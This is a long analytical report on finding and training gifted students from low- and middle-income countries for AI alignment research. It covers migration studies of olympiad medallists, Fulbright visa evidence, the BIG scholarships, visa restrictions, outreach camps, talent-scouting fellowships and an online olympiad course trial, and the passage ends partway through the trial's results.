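Multiplying each share by its output and adding the results gives 1.72 now and 2.44 afterwards, an increase of 42%. The published study gives "up to 50%". Both figures refer to the output of IMO participants, a few hundred people a year, not that of all the world's scientists.

The last column has a small error. Migrants to the United States produced 4.2 times *more* than stayers, which is 5.2 times *as much*, and the figure for other migrants should be 3.2. Correcting both figures raises the answer to 44%.

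The last column also introduces the causal assumption that people who would otherwise have stayed at home would become as productive as those who have already left. Agarwal and colleagues state this explicitly. They also assume that new arrivals would neither take places from other researchers nor make their colleagues more productive. Another difficulty is that the survey asked about first degrees, while the output figures are for people working in the United States at least 16 years after their medal.

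Migrants could easily have been more promising before they moved. The study compared people with the same IMO score, but the score explains only a small part of how careers differ, so migrants and those who stayed could still differ a lot in ambition, health, family duties or research ability. A medallist who wants to be a mathematician has more reason to go to Princeton than one who wants to work at a bank in Budapest, and would have published far more even if both had stayed.

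Only the gain from extra migrants is in doubt, because people who have already moved would keep their present output whatever explains the gap. If moving causes half of the gap in output, the 42% gain falls to about 21%. If it causes a quarter, the gain is about 11%, and if selection explains the whole gap, there is no gain. The study of medallists cannot distinguish between these cases.

### Scientists who had to leave the United States

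Kahn and MacGarvie used a visa rule to make a better comparison, between foreign scientists who had to leave the United States after studying there and similar scientists who were free to stay. The American government's Fulbright programme pays for foreign students to study in the country, usually on a J-1 visa. Fulbright students must then spend at least two years abroad before they can return on a work visa, and waivers are rare. Most other foreign students face no such rule.

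Researchers matched 223 Fulbright scholars who had earned American doctorates in science or engineering, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s, with other foreign students from the same department and period, and with the same supervisor where possible. The Fulbright scholars spent 78% of their later years outside the United States, compared with 33% for the others. If the two groups were equally able when they graduated, any later difference in output should come from that 45-point difference in location. Scaling up the difference in output gives an estimate of how living outside the United States affects a scientist's output.

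The effect depended heavily on where the scientist lived:

| Output compared with being in the United States | Country with middling income for the sample | Country in the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All publications | 57% fewer | 8% fewer, could be chance |
| First-author publications | 62% fewer | no clear difference |
| Publications in leading journals | 80% fewer | 18% fewer, could be chance |

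A loss of 57% means the same scientist would publish about 2.3 times as much in the United States. The loss in citations was larger, at about 80%. The version published eight years later, *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016), also found a large loss in poor countries and none in rich ones.

These results are the best evidence that moving, or at least not having to go back, makes researchers more productive, but they have weaknesses. In a simple comparison of scientists inside and outside the United States, those abroad published 30% less. Kahn and MacGarvie expected this gap to shrink once they allowed for selection, but it grew to 54%, and they could not fully explain why. Fulbright scholars had published slightly less before graduating, though the difference could be chance, and Kahn and MacGarvie warn that they may have overstated the loss.

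Splitting the result by income also required a stronger assumption. The visa rule determines whether people leave but not whether they go to a rich or a poor country, so the study used each scientist's home region and its income to help predict where they would live. This works only if growing up in a poorer country has no other effect on someone's later output, which is doubtful. The study included no Fulbright scholars from India or China, two of the largest sources of AI researchers.

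Together, the two studies suggest that moving from a poor country to a strong research environment often helps a great deal, perhaps doubling the number of papers someone writes. They give much less reason to prefer the United States to Britain or another rich country. If people from rich countries gain little by moving, the 42% estimate is too high even without a selection effect. The survey figures imply that about 30% of the extra migrants would come from rich countries, and leaving out their gains would lower the estimate to roughly 30%.

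Moving to London could matter more for alignment researchers than the results for science as a whole suggest. A physicist can find a good department in most rich countries, but an alignment researcher in Madrid or Seoul may have no group nearby. Kahn and MacGarvie found that, even in rich countries, scientists abroad were less often the last author of a paper, who usually runs the laboratory. The share of their papers with a co-author at another American institution was also about 26 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 49%.

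However, living abroad had no detectable effect on the share of papers that scientists wrote with their former supervisor. Distance seems to interfere more with forming new working relationships than with keeping old ones. If that holds for alignment research, a few months at a hub followed by work from home might provide much of the benefit of a permanent move. Nobody has tested this, but MATS may already have the records to do so because it lets fellows do the funded extension remotely.

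### Which talented people already leave

A scholarship is wasted on someone who would have moved anyway, so it helps to know who leaves without one. *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration* (Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé, 2023) followed Indian students who took the 2010 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), a group of public universities. About 450,000 people took the exam for fewer than 10,000 places.

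Eight years later, nine of the top ten scorers, 62% of the top 100 and 36% of the top 1,000 had moved abroad. Most of the migrants left for graduate study, and about two thirds chose the United States. Even within this group, all of whom had scored in the top 0.2%, the best students were the most likely to leave. Migration can therefore select strongly for ability, which is a reason for caution about the IMO study.

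The university a student attended also mattered. Among 2,470 top scorers, those who attended one of the five oldest IITs were about four percentage points more likely to emigrate than those with the same exam score who studied elsewhere. They were also 5.4 points more likely to pursue a doctorate abroad, a proportionally larger difference because the rate among students at other colleges was 4.2%.

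The name "Indian Institute of Technology" (IIT) may by itself lead some graduates to study abroad. In 2012, after four decades of discussion, the engineering college of Banaras Hindu University became an IIT. Its staff and teaching stayed the same, and students already enrolled had not known when the change would come. Choudhury and colleagues compared 1,956 students who graduated between 2005 and 2015. After the change, the share who went abroad for graduate school rose 5.4 percentage points above its existing trend, from a base of 10.5%. Because this compares different years at one college, something else that changed around 2012 could explain the rise. A comparison with two other colleges also showed an increase, but was less precise.

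Personal connections may help too. In a sample of only 39 Indian students who went on to computer science doctorates in the US, students tended to choose departments with professors from their own Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), while professors from other IITs made no difference to their choice.

The study did not measure what people achieved after moving, so it can't show whether migration makes them better researchers. It does suggest that money is not the only barrier. An able student at a little-known college can miss out because admissions staff don't recognise the degree. A funder who wants to change outcomes should look beyond the top 100 and the famous colleges, because many people in those groups will move abroad even without help.

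### The BIG scholarships

The largest attempt to act on this research is the BIG scholarship programme, which Agarwal and Gaule's Global Talent Fund launched in 2023. BIG first stood for "Backing Invisible Geniuses" and later for "Backing Ingenuity for Growth". According to the Center for Global Development's *The BIG Idea*, the programme began as part of the British government's AI skills package, with money from the trading firm XTX Markets.

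The University of Warwick, one of the fund's partners, offered six places for 2026 through its *GTF BIG (Backing Invisible Geniuses) Scholarship Programme*, and its rules are typical of what the fund looks for in students. Applicants needed a medal from an international olympiad in mathematics, physics, informatics, chemistry or biology, or from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. They also had to show financial need, pay fees at the overseas rate, and already hold an offer from Warwick to study mathematics, physics, computer science or engineering. Requiring an offer keeps selection simple, but students must first know to apply to a British university and get through its admissions process.

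XTX Markets (2026) reported that 30 scholars started their degrees in 2024 and 47 in 2025, from 32 countries in total. More than 80% of them were at Oxford or Cambridge. At Trinity College, Cambridge, one in three of the mathematics students who began in 2025 had a BIG scholarship. In April 2026 the firm committed $40 million to the fund, enough to add 50 scholars a year for three years.

The fund does not publish a cost per student. Dividing $40 million by 150 scholars gives about $267,000 each, but some of the money will go to olympiad training in poorer countries and research on talent, so the firm is paying less than that per scholar. Universities may also be paying part of the cost. St John's College, Cambridge, for example, shares the full cost of two scholars with the fund.

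Adding up the parts of an award gives another estimate of its cost. Warwick's award covers three years of tuition, £13,000 a year for living costs and £2,000 a year from the fund for travel and educational opportunities. Without tuition, the total is £45,000 over three years. Oxford's fees for Macic would have been £60,000 a year, or £180,000 over three years. A full award at Oxford could therefore cost about £225,000, and an award at a university with lower fees could cost much less.

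No career results exist yet. Students who started a three-year course in 2024 will not graduate until 2027, and most future researchers will then spend several more years on a doctorate. The programme can already attract very strong students. In recent years, about one in four of the world's IMO gold medallists have applied or joined.

That figure could also mean that many applicants had other good options. About half of the IMO participants from developing countries in the 2019 survey had studied abroad without BIG, and some American universities, notably MIT, recruit medallists with funded offers. Other British funders now look for the same people. The Ellison Institute of Technology (2026) pays tuition and living costs at Oxford, and its 2026 class includes olympiad medallists in mathematics, physics and informatics. The test of financial need should favour students who could not otherwise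 have studied abroad, but the fund would learn much more by tracking the medallists it turns down.

The programme also doesn't steer anyone towards alignment. Scholars can become mathematicians, physicists or traders, and no figures show how many are interested in AI safety. A funder whose only goal is alignment research would be paying for three-year degrees in the hope that a small fraction of the scholars enter the field. Paying the travel, visa and living costs of someone who already has a fellowship offer is much cheaper and more likely to lead to alignment work, but it helps only people who have got that far by themselves.

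### Visa rules in 2025 and 2026

IMO participants said in 2019 that money mattered more than the immigration climate, but the United States has more immigration restrictions now than it did then. For people of some nationalities, no scholarship can overcome those restrictions.

In September 2025 a US presidential proclamation added a $100,000 fee to new petitions for workers outside the country on the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee was due to last a year unless the president extended it. Guidance from the immigration service that October exempted most people already in the United States who were changing from another status, such as a student visa. The fee therefore makes an American degree more valuable as a way into the country. A small alignment organisation in Berkeley would struggle to hire someone directly from Nairobi, but could still hire a Kenyan who had just graduated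 from Stanford.

Entry bans are a more serious obstacle. A proclamation in June 2025 stopped or restricted entry to the United States for citizens of 19 countries. In December 2025 the president extended the list to 39, effective January 2026. Some countries, including Iran and Sudan, face total bans. Others face bans on certain visas, which for Nigeria include student and exchange visitor visas. Iran has long had one of the stronger IMO teams, and Nigeria has the largest population in Africa, so the bans exclude many of the people this approach is meant to help.

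The return requirement that Kahn and MacGarvie studied also still matters. The Institute for Progress (2024), an American think tank, pointed out that most postdoctoral researchers hold J-1 visas and that the requirement forces many of them to leave.

Britain is easier to enter but has also become less generous. Its Global Talent visa requires no job offer and is open to researchers whom an approved body endorses as leaders or potential leaders. New graduates usually depend on the Graduate visa, which lets them stay and look for work. The government has decided to cut it from two years to 18 months for people who apply from January 2027, although those with doctorates will still get three years. BIG scholars who started in 2024 will be among the first to graduate under the shorter limit. Another visa, for high-potential individuals, admits recent graduates of about 100 leading foreign universities,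 so it is little help to someone with a degree from Dhaka or Addis Ababa.

In May 2025 the European Commission announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers, including those deterred by American policy. EU rules also let foreign students and researchers stay for at least nine months after finishing their studies or research, to find a job or start a business. But most alignment employers are outside the EU, so these offers are more useful for getting a doctorate than for building a career in the field.

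Someone planning to study abroad would be wise to apply in more than one country. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if the United States closed its borders, 71% of IMO participants would study at home, because most of those bound for American universities had no offer from anywhere else.

### Brain drain

The main moral objection to moving talented people to the hubs is that it takes them from the countries that need them most. India's top exam scorers received a publicly subsidised education, and most of the top 100 then emigrated. If they had stayed, some might have taught the next generation or built the research groups that India lacks.

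Kahn and MacGarvie's later work shows that when scientists stay abroad, their home countries lose knowledge that the scientists would have brought back. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) tracked 249 Fulbright scholars and found that those who had to return home received more citations from scientists there than similar people who did not have to return. The difference was largest for low-income countries.

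However, a related study, *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (Kahn and MacGarvie), found that scientists from poorer countries who faced the return rule published less by some measures and had less influence on research worldwide. Forcing people to go back helps scientists in their home country to some extent but harms science as a whole.

Emigration can also benefit the countries people leave. Emigrants send money home, and some return with skills and contacts. The hope of emigrating can also motivate more people to study than eventually get visas. India's software industry is the usual example, since many people learned to program hoping for an American job and then worked in India. Agarwal and Gaule make a similar argument for BIG in the Center for Global Development article, reporting that its launch increased interest in their olympiad preparation courses.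 They also argue that students' own wishes should count. In the survey, 90% of participants from developing countries wanted to take their first degree abroad, but fewer than half did.

Research on whole countries has not settled how skilled migration affects the countries involved. Khanna and Morales describe the effects of skilled migration to the United States as ambiguous in theory for both sending and receiving countries. J-PAL (2025), an anti-poverty policy research centre, reviewed the evidence on science in low- and middle-income countries and found studies with opposite results. In that review, a study by Naghavi and Strozzi found that countries with more emigration were also more inventive, especially when they had strong intellectual property protection. Another, by Fry and Furman, found that women scientists who emigrate are more likely to connect researchers in their old and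 new countries if both have relatively high gender equality. Links with emigrants seem to help most where institutions at home can use them.

The objection carries less weight for alignment research than for medicine. Patients in Malawi lose care when a surgeon leaves, but a country with no alignment employers loses almost no alignment research when a medallist leaves, and any progress the medallist makes abroad benefits people everywhere. The country may still lose the one person who would have started its first research group. China, which trains many of its AI researchers at home, shows how much such groups can produce. A scholarship programme could reduce the harm by paying for visits home and supporting scholars who want to teach there, without requiring them to move back.

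## Targeted outreach to exceptional students

A scholarship changes where talented people live, but a BIG scholar can still finish a mathematics degree at Cambridge without ever hearing about alignment research. Targeted outreach tries to change what such students work on.

Fellowships choose only among people who apply, so they miss gifted students who have never heard of the field. Targeted outreach could reach some of them. Only about 1,000 students a year win olympiad medals, yet medallists go on to win a remarkable share of the major science prizes, and organisers publish their names. At $100 an hour, talking to every medallist in a given year for an hour would cost about $100,000, less than half the price of one full award at Oxford. If a few exceptional people produce much of the progress in alignment, recruiting just one of them would be worth many times the effort.

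### How the idea developed

In the early 2010s the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted researchers at the level of IMO medallists, and people following its work argued online about whether that made sense. Defenders said contest results gave fewer false positives than almost any other sign of ability available before a research career begins. For that reason, the organisers of SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted secondary school students, relied heavily on contest results to choose students.

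Critics answered that there were very few olympiad medallists and that they were no more altruistic or determined than anyone else. One former medallist recalled that two teammates were studying medicine for the money. Another critic pointed out that a new medallist would need five to ten more years of study before doing even basic research.

The two sides also disagreed about how much competition a recruiter would face. An informatics medallist had heard from many companies, mostly start-ups and trading firms. An IMO gold medallist from a country with only four golds in its history had gone 20 years without a call or email about a project. Outreach would probably add most in countries like that one, where few recruiters look.

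By 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was inviting proposals for camps, scholarships and workshops for promising young people. It cited its survey of about 200 people who, in its advisers' view, could do good work on the long-term future. On average, respondents had first encountered these ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. Some wished they had heard of them before university so that they could have chosen their degree accordingly. But the survey mainly covered people who were already persuaded, so it was unlikely to include anyone who heard the arguments at 16 and lost interest, or who came to regret a summer camp.

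The following year the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, offered $5,000 for each new project idea it adopted. One entry in *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022) proposed offering about 30 books to each of 10,000 libraries, at roughly $20 a book. At the entry's estimate of $200,000 for the value of one new contributor to the effective altruism movement, the $6 million scheme would need to produce 30 contributors to justify its cost, or one for every 10,000 books. Sending the same books to people who show strong signs of talent should produce more contributors per book, which is the basic argument for targeting. FTX collapsed that November, and many outreach projects in low- and middle-income countries then stalled or closed for lack of money.

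### Condor Camp in Brazil and South Africa

Condor Camp runs a residential course for Brazilian university students that first covered several global risks and later focused on AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 for it, followed by one of $652,465, which is listed in Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024*.

The organisers look for talent mainly at leading universities, but attending one is a much weaker signal of talent than an olympiad medal. This approach can also draw on a narrow pool. FGV, a Brazilian university with a selective mathematics school, reported that seven of its students attended one camp and that two earlier participants returned to help run it.

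Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a funding proposal with a later report on results, includes findings from a survey the organisers sent to the Brazilian students six to twelve months after two of the camps. Of those asked, 70% replied. The organisers report that 4% of alumni held positions in AI safety, 23% were doing some research and 25% were building local groups. The 4% includes part-time fellowships, so few had found a job in the field. If the percentages cover only those who replied, the true figures are probably lower, since people who had lost interest had less reason to answer.

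At the latest Brazilian camp, 82% of participants thought they probably wouldn't have achieved similar outcomes without it. Participants can't observe what they would otherwise have done, and they may want to please their hosts. But the camp planned to favour students who were new to AI safety, which makes a real counterfactual effect more plausible than at a fellowship that selects for commitment. José Pedro Faustino, a mathematics and computer science student at the University of São Paulo, first heard about AI safety at the camp. According to *Contributors*, a page of researchers' biographies, he then won a grant to study deep learning and created a follow-up course for other alumni.

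In November 2024 the team ran a week-long camp in South Africa for 24 people. Condor Camp gives the total cost as $61,004, but the items it lists add up to about $66,400, so the camp cost between $2,500 and $2,800 per participant. Eight participants later applied for entry-level positions such as fellowships. All eight passed the first screening, and two got further. Another two worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town, and participants founded AI safety groups at two universities.

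Surveys before and after the camp also show a limit of outreach. The number of participants who saw lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to 8, but the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10, because they had learned enough about the field to see that they might not be able to afford to enter it.

Open events cost far less than targeted camps. A weekend research event in Bogotá attracted 179 applicants and cost $104 per participant, according to its organiser's account, *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. The organiser concluded that organisers' time was the limit, since there was enough talent and money. A similar event in Chile, described in *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*, drew 40 students of varied ability, who produced 13 submissions. A weekend teaches much less than a residential week, so the costs are not directly comparable. But a targeted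 camp that costs 25 times as much per participant needs to produce many more researchers per participant to justify its cost, and nobody has published figures showing whether it does.

### Impact Academy's fellowship

Impact Academy, a non-profit that runs fellowships for people from around the world, has used talent signals more explicitly. For its Global AI Safety Fellowship, Impact Academy's *Talent Identification Advisor*, a job advertisement, told recruiters to look for:

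- medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics, informatics or physics
- people in the top 0.1% of a highly competitive university entrance exam, such as India's Joint Entrance Examination for engineering
- first authors of leading machine learning papers
- people with more than a year's experience in machine learning at a big technology company or a quantitative trading firm
- graduates of the best technical universities in their region

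Candidates also needed at least a mild interest in alignment. The exam criterion alone covers far more people than the olympiads do. In India in 2010, the top 0.1% would have been about 450 students. Many of them would have moved abroad without any help, as Choudhury and colleagues found, but few would have done so to work on alignment. Including people who already had technical jobs shortens the time between first contact and useful research.

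Impact Academy paid these recruiters $30 an hour for a suggested 10 to 12 hours a week, for up to eight weeks, plus $2,000 for each new candidate who won a placement. They could search LinkedIn, ask professors, or contact olympiad and programming communities. A recruiter who worked 12 hours a week for all eight weeks would have cost about $2,900 before any bonus, so finding people was cheap compared with training them.

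The fellowship lasted three to six months, with funding for salary, living expenses and research. Fellows were to work in person at organisations such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. If a visa was late, Impact Academy would let them start from a shared office in another hub. Selection took four to six weeks beforehand. The earliest start was February or March 2025, according to Opportunities for Africans, a site that lists scholarships and jobs.

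Impact Academy does not appear to have published how many people it approached, how many it placed, or what they did next. Few other data in this area would be as useful, because the recruiters should have records of what marked each candidate as exceptional. Comparing olympiad medallists with, say, former traders would show which group was more likely to accept a placement and do well in it.

### A novel for Russian olympiad winners

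The cheapest attempt gave students copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A Russian group had printed 21,000 copies with crowdfunded money. In December 2022 it began offering them to winners of international and Russian olympiads, often with non-fiction books about AI and existential risk. About 1,500 current and former students received books, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Delivery cost about $5 a copy, or roughly $7,500 in total if each student received one copy.

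Every recipient had asked for the book, so the group had a list of very able people who had shown some interest. It had no time to follow up, except for one email to some recipients who were still at school, advertising the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows. The organiser asked for a Russian-speaking researcher to go through the medallists one by one, send the promising ones a short summary of the risks from AI, and offer a call.

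Two IMO medallists disagreed about the plan. One thought olympiad medallists were not an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. The other found the plan extremely reasonable and had entered AI safety partly because of reading the novel ten years earlier. The organiser added that nearly everyone of Russian origin now in AI safety had come through the novel, and that an informatics gold medallist had recently been in touch while working through a technical alignment course. These stories all come from people who entered the field, so they can't show what share of readers would enter it.

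No follow-up results appear to exist. Someone could still run a good, inexpensive test by offering a call to a random half of the list and checking a few years later how many people in each half work on alignment. A test with only 60 top medallists would miss a small effect, but the full list might be large enough to detect a useful one.

### Finding students who have no medal yet

Like the olympiad records, all of these projects miss students whom nobody has noticed yet. *Exceptional mathematics talent and professional prospects* reports a survey of Mexicans who competed at the IMO between 2000 and 2013, in which support from families and committed teachers stood out as important.

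The best causal evidence on this earlier stage comes from the United States. *Early Mentors for Exceptional Students* (Calaway 2024) studies schoolteachers who organise a contest called Math League. It measures talent by the number of students who ranked in roughly the top 3,200 nationally in a different contest, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). It compares schools' results before and after such a teacher first became active, between 1994 and 2020.

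After a mentor arrived, the number of top scorers rose by 248% at middle schools and 110% at high schools. When Calaway compared each school only with itself in other years, the increases were 165% and 47%. These percentages are large because top scorers are rare. A mentor added about one top scorer every five years at a middle school and one every nine years at a high school. The number had been flat before the mentors arrived, and a placebo test on schools that never had a mentor showed no effect, so the mentors probably caused the rise.

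Much of the gain came from schools that started offering the AMC. Among middle schools that already took part, the estimated increase was only 18% and could be due to chance. The mentors were mostly ordinary mathematics teachers, and few had attended a selective university. A country could therefore find many more talented students without first finding brilliant people to teach them.

Calaway also estimated a high school mentor's effect on 8,719 students who had been top scorers in middle school. Keen students are more likely to join a contest, so a simple comparison of students with and without a mentor may reflect enthusiasm rather than the mentor's effect. To avoid this, Calaway used distance to a mentor's school. Students whose middle school was within five miles of a high school with a mentor, in the same district, were about nine percentage points more likely to have a mentor. If being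 nearby affects careers only through the mentor, dividing the difference in outcomes by those nine points gives the mentor's effect.

| Outcome | Share of all students | Increase, simple comparison | Increase, using distance (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective university | 21% | 6 points | 41 points (3 to 79) |
| Science or engineering degree | 51% | 4 points | 47 points (0 to 94) |
| Doctorate | 8% | 2 points | 23 points (−3 to 48) |
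| Research career | 9% | 2 points | 25 points (−3 to 53) |

The estimates in the last column are too uncertain to use for planning, and they are probably too high. Calaway could not see who took part in Math League, so counted students as having a mentor only if they got a perfect score in at least one of its contests. Students who took part without a perfect score may have benefited too. Leaving them out makes the nine-point difference too small, and dividing by it inflates the estimates.

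The cost of producing an extra doctorate depends heavily on which estimate of a mentor's effect is right. Calaway estimates that about 11,200 students went unnoticed over 27 years at American public high schools without a mentor, and that giving 20 schools a mentor would find one more student a year. Entering both contests costs a school $284, so each student found would cost about $5,700 in fees. An extra doctorate would then cost about $25,000 if a mentor raises that student's chance of earning one by 23 percentage points, but about $260,000 if the true effect is 2 points. Neither figure includes the teachers' time, and few of those doctorates would be in fields close to alignment.

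American schools are also much richer than most of the schools that matter here, so a randomised trial in Colombia is a closer match. Buitrago and Saavedra (2024), in *Discovering and Supporting Hidden Talents through Math Olympiads in Colombia*, grouped schools in fours by region and mathematics results, then chose two in each group at random to enter the national olympiad for free. They planned to include 260 of these schools in 2024, each entering 100 students from grades six to eleven, half of them girls. They also planned to give travel money to a random selection of finalists, which would separate the effect of the entry fee from the effect of travel costs.

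The trial will measure olympiad scores, school-leaving exams, university enrolment and completion, and eventually wages. In September 2025, the registry still listed it as under way, and it was due to end that November. No results appear to have come out since. Even good early results would be weak evidence about research outcomes, because the youngest students were only in sixth grade.

The nearest evidence is from Brazil's olympiad for public schools. *Evaluating the Impact of the Brazilian Public School Math Olympics* (Biondi, Vasconcellos and Menezes-Filho, 2012) found better mathematics results among ninth-graders at participating schools, especially among the strongest students and at schools that took part repeatedly. The study compared schools with similar recorded characteristics, but schools that choose to enter an olympiad may have more motivated teachers than those that don't.

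### Whether olympiad skill suits alignment research

Some alignment problems call for the kind of mathematics that olympiad contestants enjoy. In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine invites colleagues with no background in alignment into the field and sets out open problems in logic, probability, algebra and geometry.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can find a proof, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots playing each other seem stuck, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

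Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves the problem. It states that if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove that conditional by the same reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. FairBot is also safe from exploitation, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In one of the problems, Levine asks how long a proof the programs must be able to search for before this works.

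A gifted 18-year-old could follow that argument and might make progress on the open problem. Paul Christiano, one of the theorem's six authors, won an olympiad silver medal. But proving the theorem is only part of the research. Someone had to see that cooperation between readable programs was worth studying, and someone must now judge whether the theorem applies to real AI systems, whose workings even their developers usually can't read. Olympiads don't test either skill, because a committee has already chosen problems it considers worth solving, and they have known solutions that can be found in a few hours.

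Both are part of research taste, which Teichman's interviews suggested was the hardest skill to develop. Some people in the early debate over IMO recruits had also heard that research mathematicians learn more about a student's promise from a few hours of conversation than from contest scores. Most alignment research is experimental, so proofs are a small part of it.

AI has strengthened this objection. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had got perfect scores on that year's IMO. A medal still shows a student's ability, because contestants work without such tools. But medals have predicted success partly because few people could solve hard, well-defined problems, and AI systems can now do much of that work. In the area of Levine's example, researchers have built an automated pipeline that writes machine-checked proofs of cooperation between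 pairs of programs. The link between medals and later achievement may therefore be weaker for today's contestants.

Mathematical ability remains useful for judging what AI produces. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that gives a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. A proof checker would accept it, and only someone who understood the mathematics would notice the difference. A proof that an AI system is safe could have the same flaw. Former medallists may be unusually good at spotting such flaws, though nobody seems to have tested this.

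A talent signal also doesn't measure what someone wants to do. In Calaway's sample of 24,434 top scorers in the high school contests, 14% had studied mathematics and only 11% had gone into research. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was a top scorer, so selecting by score finds people who build powerful AI as well as people who might make it safe. Some recruits from low- and middle-income countries have reportedly accepted the arguments about AI risk, moved abroad to train, and ended up making AI more capable.

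Olympiad results are therefore better for deciding whom to contact than whom to fund. A short mentored research project would show much more about a student's research taste and motivation. *Carreras con Impacto*, a programme for Latin American students, runs projects of this kind. Students must define their own question and work at least 10 hours a week for 14 weeks. One participant, Fernando Avalos, worked on reproducing a published interpretability method and later co-founded an AI safety group in Colombia.

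### Approaching people under 18

Many olympiad contestants are still at school, and the survey that gave 16 as the best age supports reaching them there. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy described this as a sensitive area, warned that programmes could expose young people to bad experiences, and referred applicants to an adviser.

The danger is greatest at residential camps. A teenager away from home, among admired adults who believe that AI could kill everyone, is in a poor position to weigh the argument or say no. The belief may frighten them, and it can influence their choice of degree, friends and career before they have met anyone who disagrees. Money adds to the pressure. One idea in the 2021 call was a $20,000 scholarship for undergraduates, with an application that required serious engagement with effective altruism. A 16-year-old from a poor family would find the same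 offer very hard to refuse.

Supporters can reply that universities, armies and sports clubs also recruit teenagers, and that students this age have to choose degrees anyway, so withholding information about AI could leave them worse prepared. Many also enjoy the camps. In *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, an organiser of a European summer programme for gifted teenagers reports that 72% of participants gave a 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how glad they were to have come. The organiser also admits that setbacks could have ended the programme if staff had not dealt with them at the last moment. The rating can't capture regret that comes years later, and an overall figure reveals little about the one student who had a bad time.

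Using the Russian mailing list to recruit students for a career is also a problem because they gave their addresses to receive a book, and neither they nor their parents had agreed to this other use.

Organisers can avoid most of these risks by teaching younger students mathematics or machine learning, with their parents' knowledge, and waiting until they are adults to make any appeal about careers. Condor Camp recruits university students, and most of Impact Academy's criteria describe people who are even older. Waiting until 18 gives up some of the benefit the survey's respondents had in mind, but organisers would still reach people who are two years younger than those respondents were, on average, when they first heard about the subject.

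## Remote training and mentorship

Outreach can find a gifted student in a country with no alignment researchers, but the student then needs someone to learn from. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) describe a 16-year-old they call Kevin, from Mindanao in the southern Philippines. He has entered mathematics contests since he was ten, but training for the national olympiad takes place in Manila. An online class would save him a ferry journey of two to three days.

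Remote training needs no visa, so it can reach students in Iran or Nigeria who are subject to American entry bans. Participants can keep a job or finish a degree, and someone who turns out to dislike research loses only a few evenings a week. A single programme can also take people from many countries. In autumn 2025 the mentorship programme SPAR had 309 participants from 55 countries, according to Kairos, which runs it.

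Remote programmes are also cheap. AI Safety Camp, which is entirely online, needed about $61,000 to pay its organisers for an edition with 25 projects. With five people on each project, as in an earlier edition, that comes to about $490 a person. One full BIG award at Oxford would pay for roughly 600 such places, though this doesn't count the project leaders' time.

Low cost per place matters only if people learn something and keep going. The best evidence on both comes from mathematics teaching.

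### A randomised trial with 620 olympiad students

Agarwal and Gaule asked national olympiad organisations in 44 countries, mainly developing ones, to nominate their best students. Nominees had typically finished in the top 20 of their national competition. They were 16 or 17 on average, and 23% were girls. Most were fairly well off for their countries. Three quarters had a parent with a degree, and 96% had internet access at home.

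Students had to complete a consent form, a survey and, in all but the pilot group, a two-hour test of nine problems. The later groups also attended a two-day online workshop, and the organisers dropped anyone who barely took part. Most people in the trial had therefore already shown some persistence, meaning that they kept working actively and were not just enrolled.

Agarwal and Gaule then sorted the students into sets of four with similar test scores and chose two from each set at random for an online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. Art of Problem Solving, an American company that has taught most recent members of the US olympiad team, ran the course for 18 weeks. Each week had a 90-minute live class, conducted in text, and homework with individual feedback, which together took four to five hours.

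The other 310 students got the course's textbook as an e-book, with a study plan but no teacher, deadlines or feedback. The trial therefore measures what live teaching adds to good free materials. It can't show how much either group learned compared with students who received nothing.

About 20 weeks after the start, both groups had two hours to solve six new problems online. The top third won $500 each, or more in the pilot. The exam was very hard, and average scores in the course's four cohorts were between 5 and 13 out of 42.

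### How 0.16 becomes 0.66

The main result is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone offered the course with everyone offered the book, whether or not they used it. Because students were assigned at random, the comparison is fair even if many dropped out. Students offered the course scored 0.165 standard deviations higher, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.31. If scores followed a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

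About half of the students took part in the course for a week or less, and only 15% stayed active throughout. On average, students took part for about a month.

Comparing students who stayed with students who left would not show what the course did for people who took it, because of the selection effect: the keenest students are likely to stay. Agarwal and Gaule instead used an instrumental-variable estimate. Calaway used the same method with distance to a mentor's school, and here random assignment takes the place of distance. Assignment to the course raised the average score by 0.165 standard deviations and raised average participation by 1.053 months. If the whole gain came through those months, then:

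gain per month = 0.165 ÷ 1.053 = 0.157 standard deviations

Eighteen weeks is 4.1 calendar months or 4.5 four-week months, so taking part throughout would have an effect of 0.65 to 0.71 standard deviations. Agarwal and Gaule give 0.66, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 75th on a bell curve. The margin of error grows with the estimate, and the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 1.1.

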